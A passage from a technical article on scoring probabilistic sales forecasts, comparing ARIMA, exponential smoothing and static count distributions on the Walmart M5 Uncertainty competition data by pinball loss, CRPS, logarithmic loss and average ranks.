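The WSPL weights every level equally, so it mostly scores forecasts of totals. The nine upper levels contain 154 series and carry three quarters of the weight. The 30,490 product-store series together carry one twelfth, the same as the single series of total sales. Product sales are harder to forecast, which partly offsets this. The three product levels carry a quarter of the weight but contributed 43% of de Rezende and colleagues' score. Still, their entry ranked first at product-store level and only sixth overall. A product that sold nothing in a store during the 28 days before the test has zero weight at product-store level, so errors in forecasting it there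 don't affect the score.

### The ARIMA example, scored

The previous section compared a normal distribution with a negative binomial distribution of the same mean and variance. Suppose the negative binomial is the true distribution. Its median is 0, and a forecast of 0 never overestimates and falls short by one unit on average, which gives a quantile loss of 0.5 × 1, or 0.500. The normal median is 1, and a forecast of 1 misses by 1.045 units on average, which gives a loss of 0.523.

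The table gives the expected pinball loss at each level, before scaling. The last column sets the normal distribution's negative quantiles to zero.

| Level | Negative binomial | Normal | Normal, no negative quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.241 | 0.165 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.523 | 0.523 |
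| 0.75 | 0.523 | 0.529 | 0.529 |
| 0.835 | 0.443 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| 0.975 | 0.143 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 0.995 | 0.042 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Average | 0.233 | 0.258 | 0.242 |

The normal distribution has a quantile loss about 5% higher than the true distribution at the median, 10% higher at 0.975 and 61% higher at 0.995. Averaged over the nine levels, its loss is 11% higher, or 4% higher without the negative quantiles. So more than half of the excess loss comes from forecasts of negative sales, which one line of code can fix.

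The nine-level average loss barely reflects errors at the top of the distribution. A store that stocks the normal 0.995 quantile, rounded down, will run short about seven times as often as it intended, but the poor quantile raises the average by only 1.2%. Losses at extreme upper levels are small because most forecasts there are overestimates, which add almost nothing per unit. De Rezende and colleagues' entry scored 0.332 at the median, 0.061 at 0.975 and 0.017 at 0.995, and the four outermost of the nine levels supplied 11% of its total. An M5 entrant could therefore neglect the far upper tail with little effect on its score, although stores need that part of the distribution to set safety stock.

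### Levels where every forecast is zero

At the four lowest levels, the negative binomial and the truncated normal have the same losses because both forecast zero, and the expected loss of a zero forecast is $\tau$ times average sales. No sensible method can reduce the loss at these levels, which in the example is 21% of the negative binomial's total.

Two 2026 studies score only the median and higher quantiles, because the lower quantile forecasts are zero for most series and methods. *fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026), which presents an R package of forecasting methods for series with many zeros, keeps the five M5 levels from 0.5 upwards. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026), which compares local and global models, uses 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99.

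Leaving out the tied levels makes the remaining differences look larger. In the example, the truncated normal's excess loss rises from 4% to 5%. But leaving them out also hides the error from negative quantiles. A normal forecast that keeps them has a loss 11% above that of the true distribution on nine levels but only 5% above it on the upper five, so ARIMA may look better in a study that drops the lower levels than it did in the M5.

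On very sparse series, some methods tie at the median too. Damato, Zambon and colleagues tested eleven methods on monthly demand for Royal Air Force spare parts, where 90% of the values are zero, and seven of them had the same scaled loss at the 0.5 level. Only higher quantile levels can distinguish such methods.

### Why scores differ between papers

A scaled pinball loss of 0.4 in one paper and 0.8 in another may describe equally good forecasts. One reason is that many authors double the pinball loss so that it equals the absolute error at the median, while the M5 formula does not. Damato, Zambon and colleagues also omit the factor of two from their formula, but they equate their scaled loss at the 0.5 quantile with the mean absolute scaled error, a standard measure for point forecasts that is twice as large by that formula.

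The choice of scale matters more than whether the pinball loss is doubled. Damato, Zambon and colleagues divide the loss by the naive forecast's error, as the M5 did. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues divide it by the loss of the series' empirical quantile at the same level, measured on the past data used to compute that quantile. A value of 1 means the forecast did as well as the empirical quantile did on that past data. They double the pinball loss too, but in both the numerator and the denominator, so the factor cancels.

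The choice of scale can change how bad a wrong shape looks. If the example product's days are independent draws from the negative binomial, the average day-to-day change is 1.38. Dividing the loss by it gives 0.169 for the negative binomial and 0.176 for the truncated normal, which is still a gap of 4%. Another option is to divide the loss at each level by the loss of the empirical quantiles, which with a long sales history is almost the negative binomial's own loss. The negative binomial then scores about 1 at every level, and the truncated normal scores 1.05, 1.01, 1.04, 1.10 and 1.61 at the upper five. Averaging these five ratios makes the truncated normal look 16% worse, compared with 5% for the plain average loss over the same levels, because the second scale gives the 0.995 level as much influence as the median.

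When scores are scaled by the average day-to-day change in sales, a correct forecast for a very slow seller can score badly. Suppose a product sells one unit on one day in 250. Its true quantiles are zero at all nine levels, and its average day-to-day change is about 0.008. In nine out of ten 28-day periods it sells nothing, and a forecast of zero scores a perfect 0. In a period with one sale, the same correct forecast scores about 2.2, which is 13 times the example product's 0.169. The M5's dollar weights gave such products little influence on the overall score. Both 2026 studies instead take a plain mean over series, so a product that sells a few units a year counts as much as the store's best seller.

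Scaling by a constant cannot correct for spread that changes within a series. Bolin and Wallin (2019) point out in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* that averages of the CRPS give more weight to observations with large uncertainty, and they propose a scaled version. Under the unscaled CRPS, errors in a product's busy weeks count for more than errors in its quiet weeks, which a retailer may or may not want.

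### Mean scores and ranks

Some researchers avoid choosing a scale by ranking the methods on each series and averaging the ranks, but average ranks and mean scores can disagree. In an earlier comparison on the M5 product-store series, a static Poisson distribution was competitive at high quantiles by average rank but worse than most methods by mean scaled score. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) explains the conflict and argues for using the mean score.

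They simulated 100,000 test sets from a standard normal distribution and compared two forecasts. One was the true distribution, and the other had a standard deviation of 0.85 where the truth is 1. At the 0.99 level, the mean loss favoured the true distribution at every length of test set. The average rank, where 1 is best and 2 is worst, did not:

| Days in each test set | True distribution | Too narrow |
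|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| 28 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.37 | 1.63 |

The narrow forecast's 0.99 quantile is 1.98, and the true one is 2.33. If no value in a test set exceeds 1.98, the narrow forecast scores better because it overestimates by less. This happens in 51% of 28-day test sets. In many of the others, the narrow forecast loses by a wide margin, but its rank doesn't depend on the size of the margin. The mean score estimates the average difference between two methods, while the rank shows whether the median difference is above or below zero. For high quantiles, the mean and median differences can have opposite signs.

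The same happens in the running example. At the 0.995 level, the negative binomial forecast is 8 units and the normal forecast is 4.86, and the normal forecast's expected loss is 61% higher. Yet the normal forecast scores better in about 57% of 28-day periods, because in most of them the product never sells six or more units in a day. A table of average ranks would therefore wrongly put the normal forecast first.

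Corani and colleagues then compared static Poisson and negative binomial distributions on all 30,490 M5 product-store series. At the 0.975 quantile, the Poisson had the better average rank with short test sets and the negative binomial with longer ones. At 0.995, the Poisson had the better average rank for every length up to the full 28 days. The negative binomial had the better mean scaled score at both quantiles and every length, whether the scores were scaled by the naive forecast's error, average sales, or the past loss of the empirical distribution. The two criteria agreed elsewhere, with the negative binomial better by CRPS and the Poisson better at 0.75 and 0.835, so the better distribution depends on the quantile a store needs.

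Nobody knows the true distribution of Walmart's sales, so Corani and colleagues had to assume that the negative binomial was the right answer. The assumption is reasonable, since the average rank also moved towards the negative binomial as the test sets grew. The mean also uses far more evidence than the average rank. With correct forecasts, about one series in eight would exceed its 0.995 quantile at least once in 28 days, but the 30,490 series together would do so about 4,300 times. The mean pools the sizes of all these misses, whereas ranking discards the sizes within each series before pooling, so adding more series cannot recover them.

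Other common summaries share this weakness. With two methods, the win rate (the share of series on which a method comes first) is equivalent to the average rank. In the simulation, the narrow distribution had the best median score at the 0.99 level with 28 days. Averages of ratios to a reference method also gave wrong results with four-day test sets.

Using the mean leaves two practical problems. The mean depends on the choice of scale. That choice made little difference in these experiments, but Corani and colleagues advise checking at least two scales. They also have no good test of whether a difference is large enough to matter, because with so many series the usual Diebold–Mariano test tends to find even tiny differences significant.

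### Logarithmic loss and the CRPS

The choice of loss can also change how methods rank, even among proper losses. The main alternative to the pinball loss and the CRPS is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome zero probability. For example, an empirical distribution that has never included a sale of twelve units gets an infinite logarithmic loss on the first day the product sells twelve, while its pinball loss is large but finite.

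Buchweitz and colleagues proved that the CRPS penalises a forecast that is too wide more than one that is too narrow by the same factor. The logarithmic loss does the reverse for normal distributions. If the truth is a standard normal distribution, doubling the standard deviation adds 0.092 to the expected CRPS, and halving it adds 0.046. The same errors add 0.318 and 0.807 to the expected logarithmic loss. Both expected losses are lowest when the forecast matches the true distribution, so the difference affects only imperfect forecasts, which in practice includes all of them.

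The same study scored the published M5 Uncertainty forecasts of the 50 best teams with both logarithmic loss and the CRPS. It converted each team's nine quantiles into a full distribution and ranked the teams on every forecasting task. Among the top teams, those with wide forecasts ranked higher under logarithmic loss than under the CRPS, and the reverse was true for those with narrow forecasts. The comparison relies on average ranks, which Corani and colleagues consider unreliable at high quantiles, although their simulation found no such problem with the CRPS.

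The CRPS penalizes forecasts that are too narrow less than forecasts that are too wide, but the pinball loss at a single quantile can do the opposite. At the 0.975 level of the same normal example, halving the standard deviation adds 0.053 to the expected pinball loss and doubling it adds 0.040. At the 0.995 level, halving adds 0.039 and doubling adds 0.011. A retailer that sets its stock at one of these levels will therefore learn more from the pinball loss at that level than from the CRPS or a nine-level average.

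## The record of ARIMA in the M5 Uncertainty competition

The organisers of the M5 Uncertainty track used ARIMA as a benchmark for judging the entries. Each of the 909 teams that de Rezende and colleagues count had to submit nine quantiles for each of 42,840 series on each of 28 days, about 10.8 million numbers. The organisers scored these forecasts by WSPL against Walmart's actual sales from 23 May to 19 June 2016, and scored six benchmarks of their own, including ARIMA, in the same way. Teams could use prices and the calendar of events, while the ARIMA benchmark used only past sales.

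The winning team, Everyday Low SPLices, had a loss of 0.154, which was 25% lower than ARIMA's loss of about 0.205. The runner-up, GoodsForecast, scored 0.159, and De Rezende and colleagues came sixth with 0.162, so the top six were within about 5% of each other.

The competition had only one four-week test period, so the best of its 909 scores probably benefited slightly more from luck than the score of a benchmark chosen in advance. Kolassa adds that Kaggle, the website that hosted the competition, rewards risky forecasts, because a team loses nothing by finishing 50th instead of 20th, but a gamble might take it into the top ten. He doubts, though, that luck or overfitting could explain why gradient boosting (a machine learning method that adds up many small decision trees) did well so consistently.

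### Six benchmarks

The organisers' benchmarks were the naive and seasonal naive forecasts, simple exponential smoothing, a kernel estimate, ETS and ARIMA. A kernel estimate smooths a series' past values into a distribution and ignores their order, which makes it a static baseline. ETS here means exponential smoothing in which software chooses the model.

De Rezende and colleagues list their entry's own scores and its percentage improvement over each benchmark. If the entry scored $S$ and improved on a benchmark by a share $g$, the benchmark's score was

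$$S_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{S}{1-g}$$

For total sales, the entry scored 0.081 and beat ARIMA by 49%, so ARIMA scored 0.081/0.51, or 0.159. All the benchmark scores below are calculated this way. Because of rounding, ARIMA's scores may be off by up to about 0.003, or by more where the improvement was very high.

Two checks support the arithmetic. De Rezende and colleagues break the scores down by level and by quantile, and both breakdowns give the same overall score for each benchmark to within 0.003. Kolassa scored empirical quantiles, which should behave almost like a kernel estimate, on the M5 data. His scores are within 0.01 of the derived kernel scores at all twelve levels.

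| Method | All levels | Total sales | Product-store level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.489 |
| Kernel estimate | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.311 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.307 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.256 | 0.184 | 0.362 |
| ETS | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.300 |
| ARIMA | 0.205 | 0.159 | 0.303 |
| Sixth-placed entry | 0.162 | 0.081 | 0.264 |

The naive forecast, the seasonal naive forecast and simple exponential smoothing are all ARIMA models with fixed orders. Comparing their scores with those of automatic ARIMA shows that letting software choose the orders helped a lot overall. The naive forecast did worst, partly because a random walk's intervals become far too wide within a few days. For total sales, every method without a weekly pattern scored above 0.5, while repeating last week's figures reduced the score to 0.184.

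At product-store level, the weekly pattern mattered much less. The seasonal naive forecast repeats last week's sales, which are very noisy for a single product, and it did worse than both simple exponential smoothing and the kernel estimate. ARIMA beat simple exponential smoothing by only about 1%, so searching through seasonal and non-seasonal orders improved the forecasts very little for a typical product in a typical store.

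Ziel is right that ARIMA was the best of the six benchmarks, but its lead over ETS was less than 0.001, which is too small to show, from a single test period, that ARIMA is the better method.

### Totals and single products

| Level | Sixth-placed entry | ARIMA | ETS | Seasonal naive | Entry's improvement over ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Whole dataset | 0.081 | 0.159 | 0.140 | 0.184 | 49% |
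| 2 State | 0.097 | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.202 | 34% |
| 3 Store | 0.119 | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.216 | 27% |
| 4 Category | 0.102 | 0.148 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 31% |
| 5 Department | 0.121 | 0.168 | 0.175 | 0.224 | 28% |
| 6 State and category | 0.120 | 0.169 | 0.179 | 0.222 | 29% |
| 7 State and department | 0.142 | 0.203 | 0.200 | 0.245 | 30% |
| 8 Store and category | 0.141 | 0.178 | 0.183 | 0.239 | 21% |
| 9 Store and department | 0.175 | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.261 | 13% |
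| 10 Product | 0.304 | 0.323 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 6% |
| 11 Product and state | 0.274 | 0.298 | 0.295 | 0.347 | 8% |
| 12 Product and store | 0.264 | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.362 | 13% |

On average, the sixth-placed entry's loss was 29% lower than ARIMA's on the nine upper levels and 9% lower on the three product levels. ARIMA trailed by more on totals, where its assumption of normal errors does little harm, than on single products, where the assumption is plainly wrong.

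The most likely explanation is the calendar. Suppose 400 products each sell one unit a day on average, with a variance of 2.25, and a holiday raises sales by 10%. Each product's mean rises from 1 to 1.1, but if its sales follow a negative binomial distribution, its median is still zero, so overlooking the holiday doesn't make the median forecast any worse. The mean of total sales rises from 400 to 440, with a standard deviation of about 32 if the products sell independently, and overlooking the holiday raises the expected loss of the median forecast by about 68%. Real products tend to sell well on the same days, which widens the spread of the total and makes this increase smaller, but the calendar would still matter far more for the total than for a single product.

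Memorial Day fell within the test period, on 30 May. De Rezende and colleagues also identify ten days in the first half of each month, varying by state, when SNAP payments raise food sales. Their model has a separate factor for each of these patterns. A seasonal ARIMA model with a seven-day cycle cannot represent a pattern that follows the day of the month. This limitation is consistent with the scores, but the track did not test whether it explains them, because the organisers' only ARIMA benchmark had no calendar data.

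The 49% gap for total sales is weaker evidence than it looks because Level 1 is a single series, so the figure depends on one fitted model and 28 days. Total sales were easier to predict than the three states' sales for ETS, the seasonal naive forecast and the entry, but harder for ARIMA, which scored 0.159 on total sales and 0.147 on the states' sales. The software may have chosen poor ARIMA orders for total sales, and Level 1 has no other series to offset the error.

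By contrast, the 6% and 8% gaps for products summed over stores may reflect the entry's weakness more than ARIMA's strength. De Rezende and colleagues produced these forecasts by adding up simulated sales from individual stores, assuming that the stores were independent. If a product becomes popular in all ten stores at once, the sum varies more than the simulation allows. The organisers fitted ARIMA directly to the summed series, so its errors already reflected any movement the stores had in common.

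At product-store level, where stores reorder, the sixth-placed entry had the best score of all 909 teams, beating ARIMA by 13%. Ziel puts the best entries' lead at around 12%.

The choice of weights makes it hard to see how little the product-store series contributed to the gap. ARIMA's overall score was 0.043 higher than the entry's, and 84% of that difference came from the 154 series on the nine upper levels. Total sales alone accounted for 15%, about twice as much as all 30,490 product-store series together.

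### Where in the distribution ARIMA lost

| Quantile | Sixth-placed entry | ARIMA | ETS | Seasonal naive | Entry's improvement over ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 5% |
| 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.075 | 0.095 | 22% |
| 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.279 | 0.283 | 0.372 | 28% |
| 0.25 | 0.256 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.449 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.400 | 0.474 | 22% |
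| 0.75 | 0.283 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.404 | 17% |
| 0.835 | 0.229 | 0.266 | 0.283 | 0.347 | 14% |
| 0.975 | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.102 | 13% |
| 0.995 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 23% |

These scores average over all twelve levels of aggregation. ARIMA's relative deficit was largest at the 0.165 and 0.25 quantiles. It was smallest at 0.835 and 0.975, leaving aside 0.005, where the losses were tiny. In absolute terms, 48% of the difference between ARIMA and the entry came from the four quantiles below the median, 24% from the median and 28% from the four above it. A store that wants to avoid empty shelves orders by the upper quantiles, so about half of ARIMA's deficit comes from quantiles that such a store never uses.

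ARIMA's losses at the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles were nearly equal, as they would be for symmetric errors around a correct forecast. But on slow-selling products the lower quantile is usually zero and has a small loss, so the average loss should be lower at 0.25, as it was for the entry. Something therefore raised ARIMA's losses below the median. The organisers may have left negative quantiles in the product series, or ARIMA's forecasts of store and state totals may have been too high in those four weeks. De Rezende and colleagues break the scores down by level or by quantile but not by both, so their results don't settle the question.

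The 23% difference at the 0.995 quantile is consistent with the normal distribution's thin upper tail, but the loss there is so small that the difference adds only 0.0006 to the overall score. Ziel's comparison covers only the product-store level, where count models improved on ARIMA mainly at the median and the 0.75 quantile. In the running example, the normal distribution's median and 0.75 quantile were each one unit too high.

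ARIMA and ETS tied overall, but ETS had a 6% lower loss at the median, while ARIMA had a 6% lower loss at the 0.835 quantile and a 13% lower loss at the 0.975 quantile. ARIMA's advantage at high quantiles probably comes from sales totals, because ETS was slightly ahead on all three product levels and ARIMA was ahead on most of the levels above them. That advantage is therefore a weak reason to choose ARIMA for setting safety stock, which retailers hold for individual products.

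### Two readings of the gap

Makridakis and colleagues concluded that machine learning and methods that learn across many series showed great potential in the M5. The overall ranking supports this conclusion. A loss 25% lower than the best benchmark's is a large improvement in a field where many elaborate methods fail to beat exponential smoothing.

However, the entry that beat ARIMA by the most at product-store level was a statistical model, a form of exponential smoothing with negative binomial sales. Bojer (2022), in *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods*, points out that the same machine learning algorithm beat the statistical benchmarks by a wide margin in some competition entries and lost to them in others. He says this is hard to explain because using the algorithm involves many other choices, such as which inputs to construct, which past data to train on and how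 to forecast several days ahead. ARIMA users make hardly any of these choices, so they have few chances to make a bad one.

The product-store figures are the relevant ones for a store manager, and at that level the gap between ARIMA and the best of the 909 entries looks modest. ARIMA, which takes a few lines of code, has a 16% lower loss than the seasonal naive forecast, and the best entry has a 13% lower loss than ARIMA. For total sales, ARIMA's loss is 14% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, but the best entry's is 49% lower than ARIMA's. A retailer that forecasts the workload of its whole network therefore has much more to gain from a better model.

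Kolassa was surprised that ARIMA, judging from the organisers' chart, seemed to do better than his benchmarks for counts at product-store level. ARIMA's derived score was slightly better, at about 0.303 against 0.310 for the best of his static methods. He found his benchmarks competitive with the top 50 entries at this level, and by the same standard ARIMA was competitive.

The organisers also found that simple local methods may still compete on very detailed data and in the tails of the distribution. The evidence is stronger for detailed data than for the tails, where it is mixed. ARIMA came closest to the entry at the 0.005 quantile, where everyone's loss is small, and did fairly well at 0.975, but it was more than 20% behind at both 0.025 and 0.995.

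### A later run on product-store series

Recent studies of these data tend to leave out plain ARIMA. Damato, Zambon and colleagues tested eleven methods on 280 M5 series, including two models related to ARIMA with normal errors. One adds a two-state process for whether the product sells, and the other keeps the forecast mean positive. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues compared five local models with neural networks, but ARIMA was not among the five.

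*Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* is an exception. It ran ARIMA and ETS with the M5 settings alongside seven other methods on 28,903 product-store series, with the last 28 days of the data as the test. One of its scores is the discrete ranked probability score (DRPS), the version of the CRPS for whole numbers. It also reports costs when each unit left over costs 1 and each missed sale costs 4, 9 or 19. Dividing these costs by 5, 10 and 20 gives the pinball loss at the 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles, per unit sold:

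| Method | DRPS | Loss at 0.8 | Loss at 0.9 | Loss at 0.95 | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1.027 | 0.318 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 8.44 |
| ETS | 1.034 | 0.311 | 0.217 | 0.145 | 8.40 |
| Poisson, moving mean | 1.140 | 0.310 | 0.226 | 0.156 | 7.43 |
| Negative binomial, moving mean | 1.246 | 0.323 | 0.234 | 0.158 | 3.39 |
| LightGBM | 1.156 | 0.342 | 0.247 | 0.163 | 3.95 |
| LSTM | 1.208 | 0.322 | 0.229 | 0.150 | 3.90 |

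LightGBM is a gradient boosting program and the LSTM is a neural network. Although both were trained on all the series together and had price and calendar data, ARIMA had the lowest DRPS of the nine single methods. It also beat the simple average of the nine forecasts, which scored 1.124. Of the nine ways of combining forecasts that the study tried, only one did better than ARIMA, and it used weights chosen to minimise the DRPS.

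The results for quantile loss are similar. ETS was about 2% better than ARIMA at all three quantiles, which agrees with its small lead at product-store level in the competition and casts further doubt on ARIMA's apparent advantage for safety stock. ARIMA ranked second to ETS at the 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles, while the Poisson model was narrowly the best at 0.8.

ARIMA came last of the nine by logarithmic loss, largely because the study kept only 99 quantiles of each forecast and so gave zero probability to any sales above the 0.99 quantile. In the running example, the normal 0.99 quantile rounds to four units, and sales exceed it on about one day in 27, each time incurring an enormous penalty. With the correct distribution, the cut-off would be seven units, and sales would exceed it on about one day in 170. The DRPS penalizes such a miss in proportion to its size, so a forecast with the right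 level but too thin a tail scores much better on it.

The best competition entries did better than ARIMA on the same kind of product-store series, so the study's DRPS results do not show that ARIMA beats machine learning at that level. The study trained LightGBM and the LSTM on only two years of data to save computing time, and few analysts would tune a model as hard as a competitor for prize money. Its DRPS is also unscaled, so products that sell many units a day, which the normal distribution fits better, have more influence on the average. Still, the ranking of the methods hardly changed when the study scored smooth, erratic, intermittent and lumpy series separately, and 90% of the series were intermittent or lumpy.

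## Empirical quantiles and other static baselines

ARIMA models how a product's sales change from day to day and from week to week. A static baseline instead treats past sales as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so it gives the same forecast for tomorrow as for four weeks from now. In the M5, the best static methods still came within about 2% of ARIMA's score at the product-store level.

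### Computing the quantiles

Suppose a product sold these numbers of units over four weeks:

| Week | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

An empirical quantile is the smallest number of units that covers sales on the required share of past days. The product sold nothing on 18 of the 28 days, or 64%, so the median is zero. It sold at most one unit on 23 days, or 82%, so the 0.75 quantile is one. The 0.975 and 0.995 quantiles must each cover more than 27 of the 28 days, so both equal the largest daily sale, five units.

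Weekday quantiles repeat the count separately for each day of the week. The Saturdays had sales of 2, 4, 3 and 5, so Saturday's median is 3, while every quantile for Monday is 0. This captures the weekly pattern, but each quantile now uses only a seventh of the data.

The other static baselines replace the list of past sales with a formula. A Poisson distribution has one parameter, the mean, which is 0.75 here, and its variance equals its mean. The variance of these sales is 1.69, so they are overdispersed. A negative binomial distribution can match both the mean and the variance. Its variance is $\mu + \mu^2/r$, where $\mu$ is the mean, so $r$ is 0.75²/(1.69 − 0.75), or about 0.6.

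A zero-inflated Poisson distribution assumes that the product is certain to sell nothing with probability $\pi$ and otherwise follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$:

$$P(0) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,e^{-\lambda}$$

The best fit here has $\pi$ = 0.57 and $\lambda$ = 1.73, which reproduces the 64% of zeros exactly. A zero-inflated negative binomial distribution works the same way with one more parameter.

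| Probability | Empirical | Poisson | Negative binomial | Zero-inflated Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.835 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.975 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.995 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

The four lower M5 quantiles are zero in every column. The Poisson distribution gives only a 47% probability to a day without sales, so its median is too high. Its 0.995 quantile is four units, which daily sales exceeded within the four weeks.

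Of these baselines, only the negative binomial gives quantiles above the largest past sale. Empirical quantiles are limited to that maximum, which does the most harm when the history is short. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues found that the loss of empirical quantiles at the 0.99 level was 4.16 times as high on new data as on past data for 18-month series from the car trade, but 1.24 times as high for the five years of M5 data.

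### Kolassa's 2016 study

Well before the M5, Kolassa compared predictive distributions on daily sales from two European retailers, one of which kept prices steadily low, as Walmart does. A talk about that study, *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016), describes 1,000 series from each retailer and forecasts for up to 100 days ahead. It compares weekday quantiles with Poisson and negative binomial regressions, both of which used the day of the week, the price, a trend and Christmas as inputs.

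Kolassa checked each forecast by looking up the probability it had given to sales at or below the actual figure. If sales were continuous, these probabilities would spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the forecasts were correct. Because sales are counts, the probabilities bunch together. For example, a product with a 60% chance of selling nothing gets the value 0.6 on every day without a sale. Kolassa therefore replaced each value with a random number between the probability of selling fewer units than the actual figure and the probability of selling at most that many. In the example, a day without sales gets a number between 0 and 0.6. Correct forecasts then give an even spread, and a statistical test can measure how far the numbers depart from it.

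The Poisson regression failed this test badly. In Kolassa's example, a product sells 0.4 units a day on average. The chance of selling more than three units in a day is 0.08% under a Poisson distribution and 2.6% under an overdispersed negative binomial with the same mean. The weekday quantiles did about as well as the negative binomial regression, although they used no prices, trend or holidays. All three methods gave too little probability to high sales.

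A model that follows recent sales does not always forecast well. De Rezende and colleagues recount that a negative binomial model with an exponentially smoothed mean did poorly in the 2016 study, and that Kolassa attributed this to its lack of causal factors. Their own M5 entry, which added such factors to much the same model, was the best at product-store level.

### The M5 re-run

After the M5, Kolassa re-ran the Uncertainty track with six static methods for count data. He applied each method to all 42,840 series separately, using the full history of every series.

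| Method | Total sales | Product | Product and state | Product and store | Average of 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantiles | 0.501 | 0.387 | 0.339 | 0.312 | 0.443 |
| Weekday quantiles | 0.507 | 0.378 | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.428 |
| Poisson | 1.074 | 0.529 | 0.425 | 0.360 | 0.813 |
| Negative binomial | 3.034 | 0.594 | 0.437 | 0.349 | 1.872 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 1.074 | 0.460 | 0.375 | 0.327 | 0.798 |
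| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 3.034 | 0.396 | 0.341 | 0.312 | 1.236 |

A negative binomial cannot represent series with a variance at or below the mean, so Kolassa used a Conway-Maxwell-Poisson distribution for those. The zero-inflated methods reduced to the plain ones for series with no zeros, which would explain the identical scores on total sales.

The two methods that use no formula had by far the lowest average scores, but most of their lead came from the upper aggregation levels. At product-store level, the zero-inflated negative binomial tied with the empirical quantiles, and separating the weekdays improved the score by less than 1%.

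### Why fitted distributions lost to raw history

Among forecasts that stay the same every day, the empirical quantile at a given level has the lowest pinball loss on past data, for the same reason that the true quantile has the lowest expected loss. A fitted distribution can therefore at best tie on past data, and it has only one to three parameters to match nine quantiles. It can do better on future data if its smooth shape evens out sampling noise, but a history of 1,941 days leaves little noise to even out. Even the 0.995 quantile has about ten days above it.

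Kolassa fitted the negative binomial by matching the mean and variance, which may also have hurt it, because a single extreme day can dominate the variance. Suppose the invented product kept its pattern for 1,940 days and then one customer bought 100 units. The variance would rise from 1.69 to 6.76. The matched negative binomial would put 79% of its probability on zero, although the product sells nothing on only 64% of days, and its 0.75 quantile would drop from one unit to zero. The empirical quantile would still be one. The zero-inflated versions, which he fitted by maximum likelihood, are less sensitive to such days and scored better at product-store level.

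The negative binomial's scores for total sales probably reflect a software failure. At thousands of units a day, a negative binomial with the right mean and variance is smooth and single-peaked, so it should score about as well as the empirical quantiles, but its loss was six times as high. Kolassa suspected numerical instability but did not investigate, because he was interested in the product-store level. The Poisson's poor scores on totals reflect a real weakness. If a retailer sells 10,000 units a day, a Poisson distribution has a standard deviation of 100, or 1%, and an ordinary weekend moves sales by far more than that.

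With a more careful fit, the gap nearly disappears. Damato, Zambon and colleagues used software to choose among five distributions for each series, with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. On 280 M5 series, the losses of the fitted distribution and the empirical quantiles differed by at most 0.001 at four of the five upper levels, and the empirical quantiles were 3% better at 0.975. On car-parts series with at most two years of monthly data, the fitted distribution was better at every level, and at 0.995 its loss was about half that of the empirical quantiles. Fitting a distribution therefore adds little for a retailer with long sales histories, but it can help a lot with a product launched a few months ago.

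### What a change in sales costs

Kolassa suggested that ARIMA had a small lead over his count methods at product-store level because following changes in sales may matter more than treating sales as counts.

The M5 scores allow a rough test, because the benchmarks differ in what they follow.

| Method | Recent level | Weekly pattern | Total sales | Product and store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantiles | no | no | 0.501 | 0.312 |
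| Weekday quantiles | no | yes | 0.507 | 0.310 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | yes | no | 0.68 | 0.307 |
| ARIMA | yes | yes | 0.159 | 0.303 |

For total sales, neither feature helps alone, but the two together cut the loss by two thirds. At product-store level, all four methods are within 3% of each other. Kolassa's explanation is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is small.

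A calculation shows why it is so small for slow sellers. Suppose a static forecast has exactly the right quantiles for the negative binomial product with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.25. Then the mean changes, and the variance still equals μ + μ²/0.8, where μ is the new mean. The table gives the average pinball loss over the nine M5 quantile levels.

| New mean | Old quantiles | Correct quantiles | Excess loss |
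|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.138 | 0.128 | 8% |
| 1.2 | 0.279 | 0.271 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.420 | 19% |

A 20% rise in sales increases the static forecast's loss by less than the 4% that the truncated normal distribution's wrong shape added. Even when sales double, ARIMA does only slightly better than the outdated quantiles. If it adjusts to the new mean of 2 but keeps its old error standard deviation of 1.5, its loss is 0.492, against 0.498 for the quantiles. When sales halve, ARIMA's loss is 0.151, about 10% higher than the outdated quantiles' loss, because it forecasts a median of half a unit when the correct median is zero.

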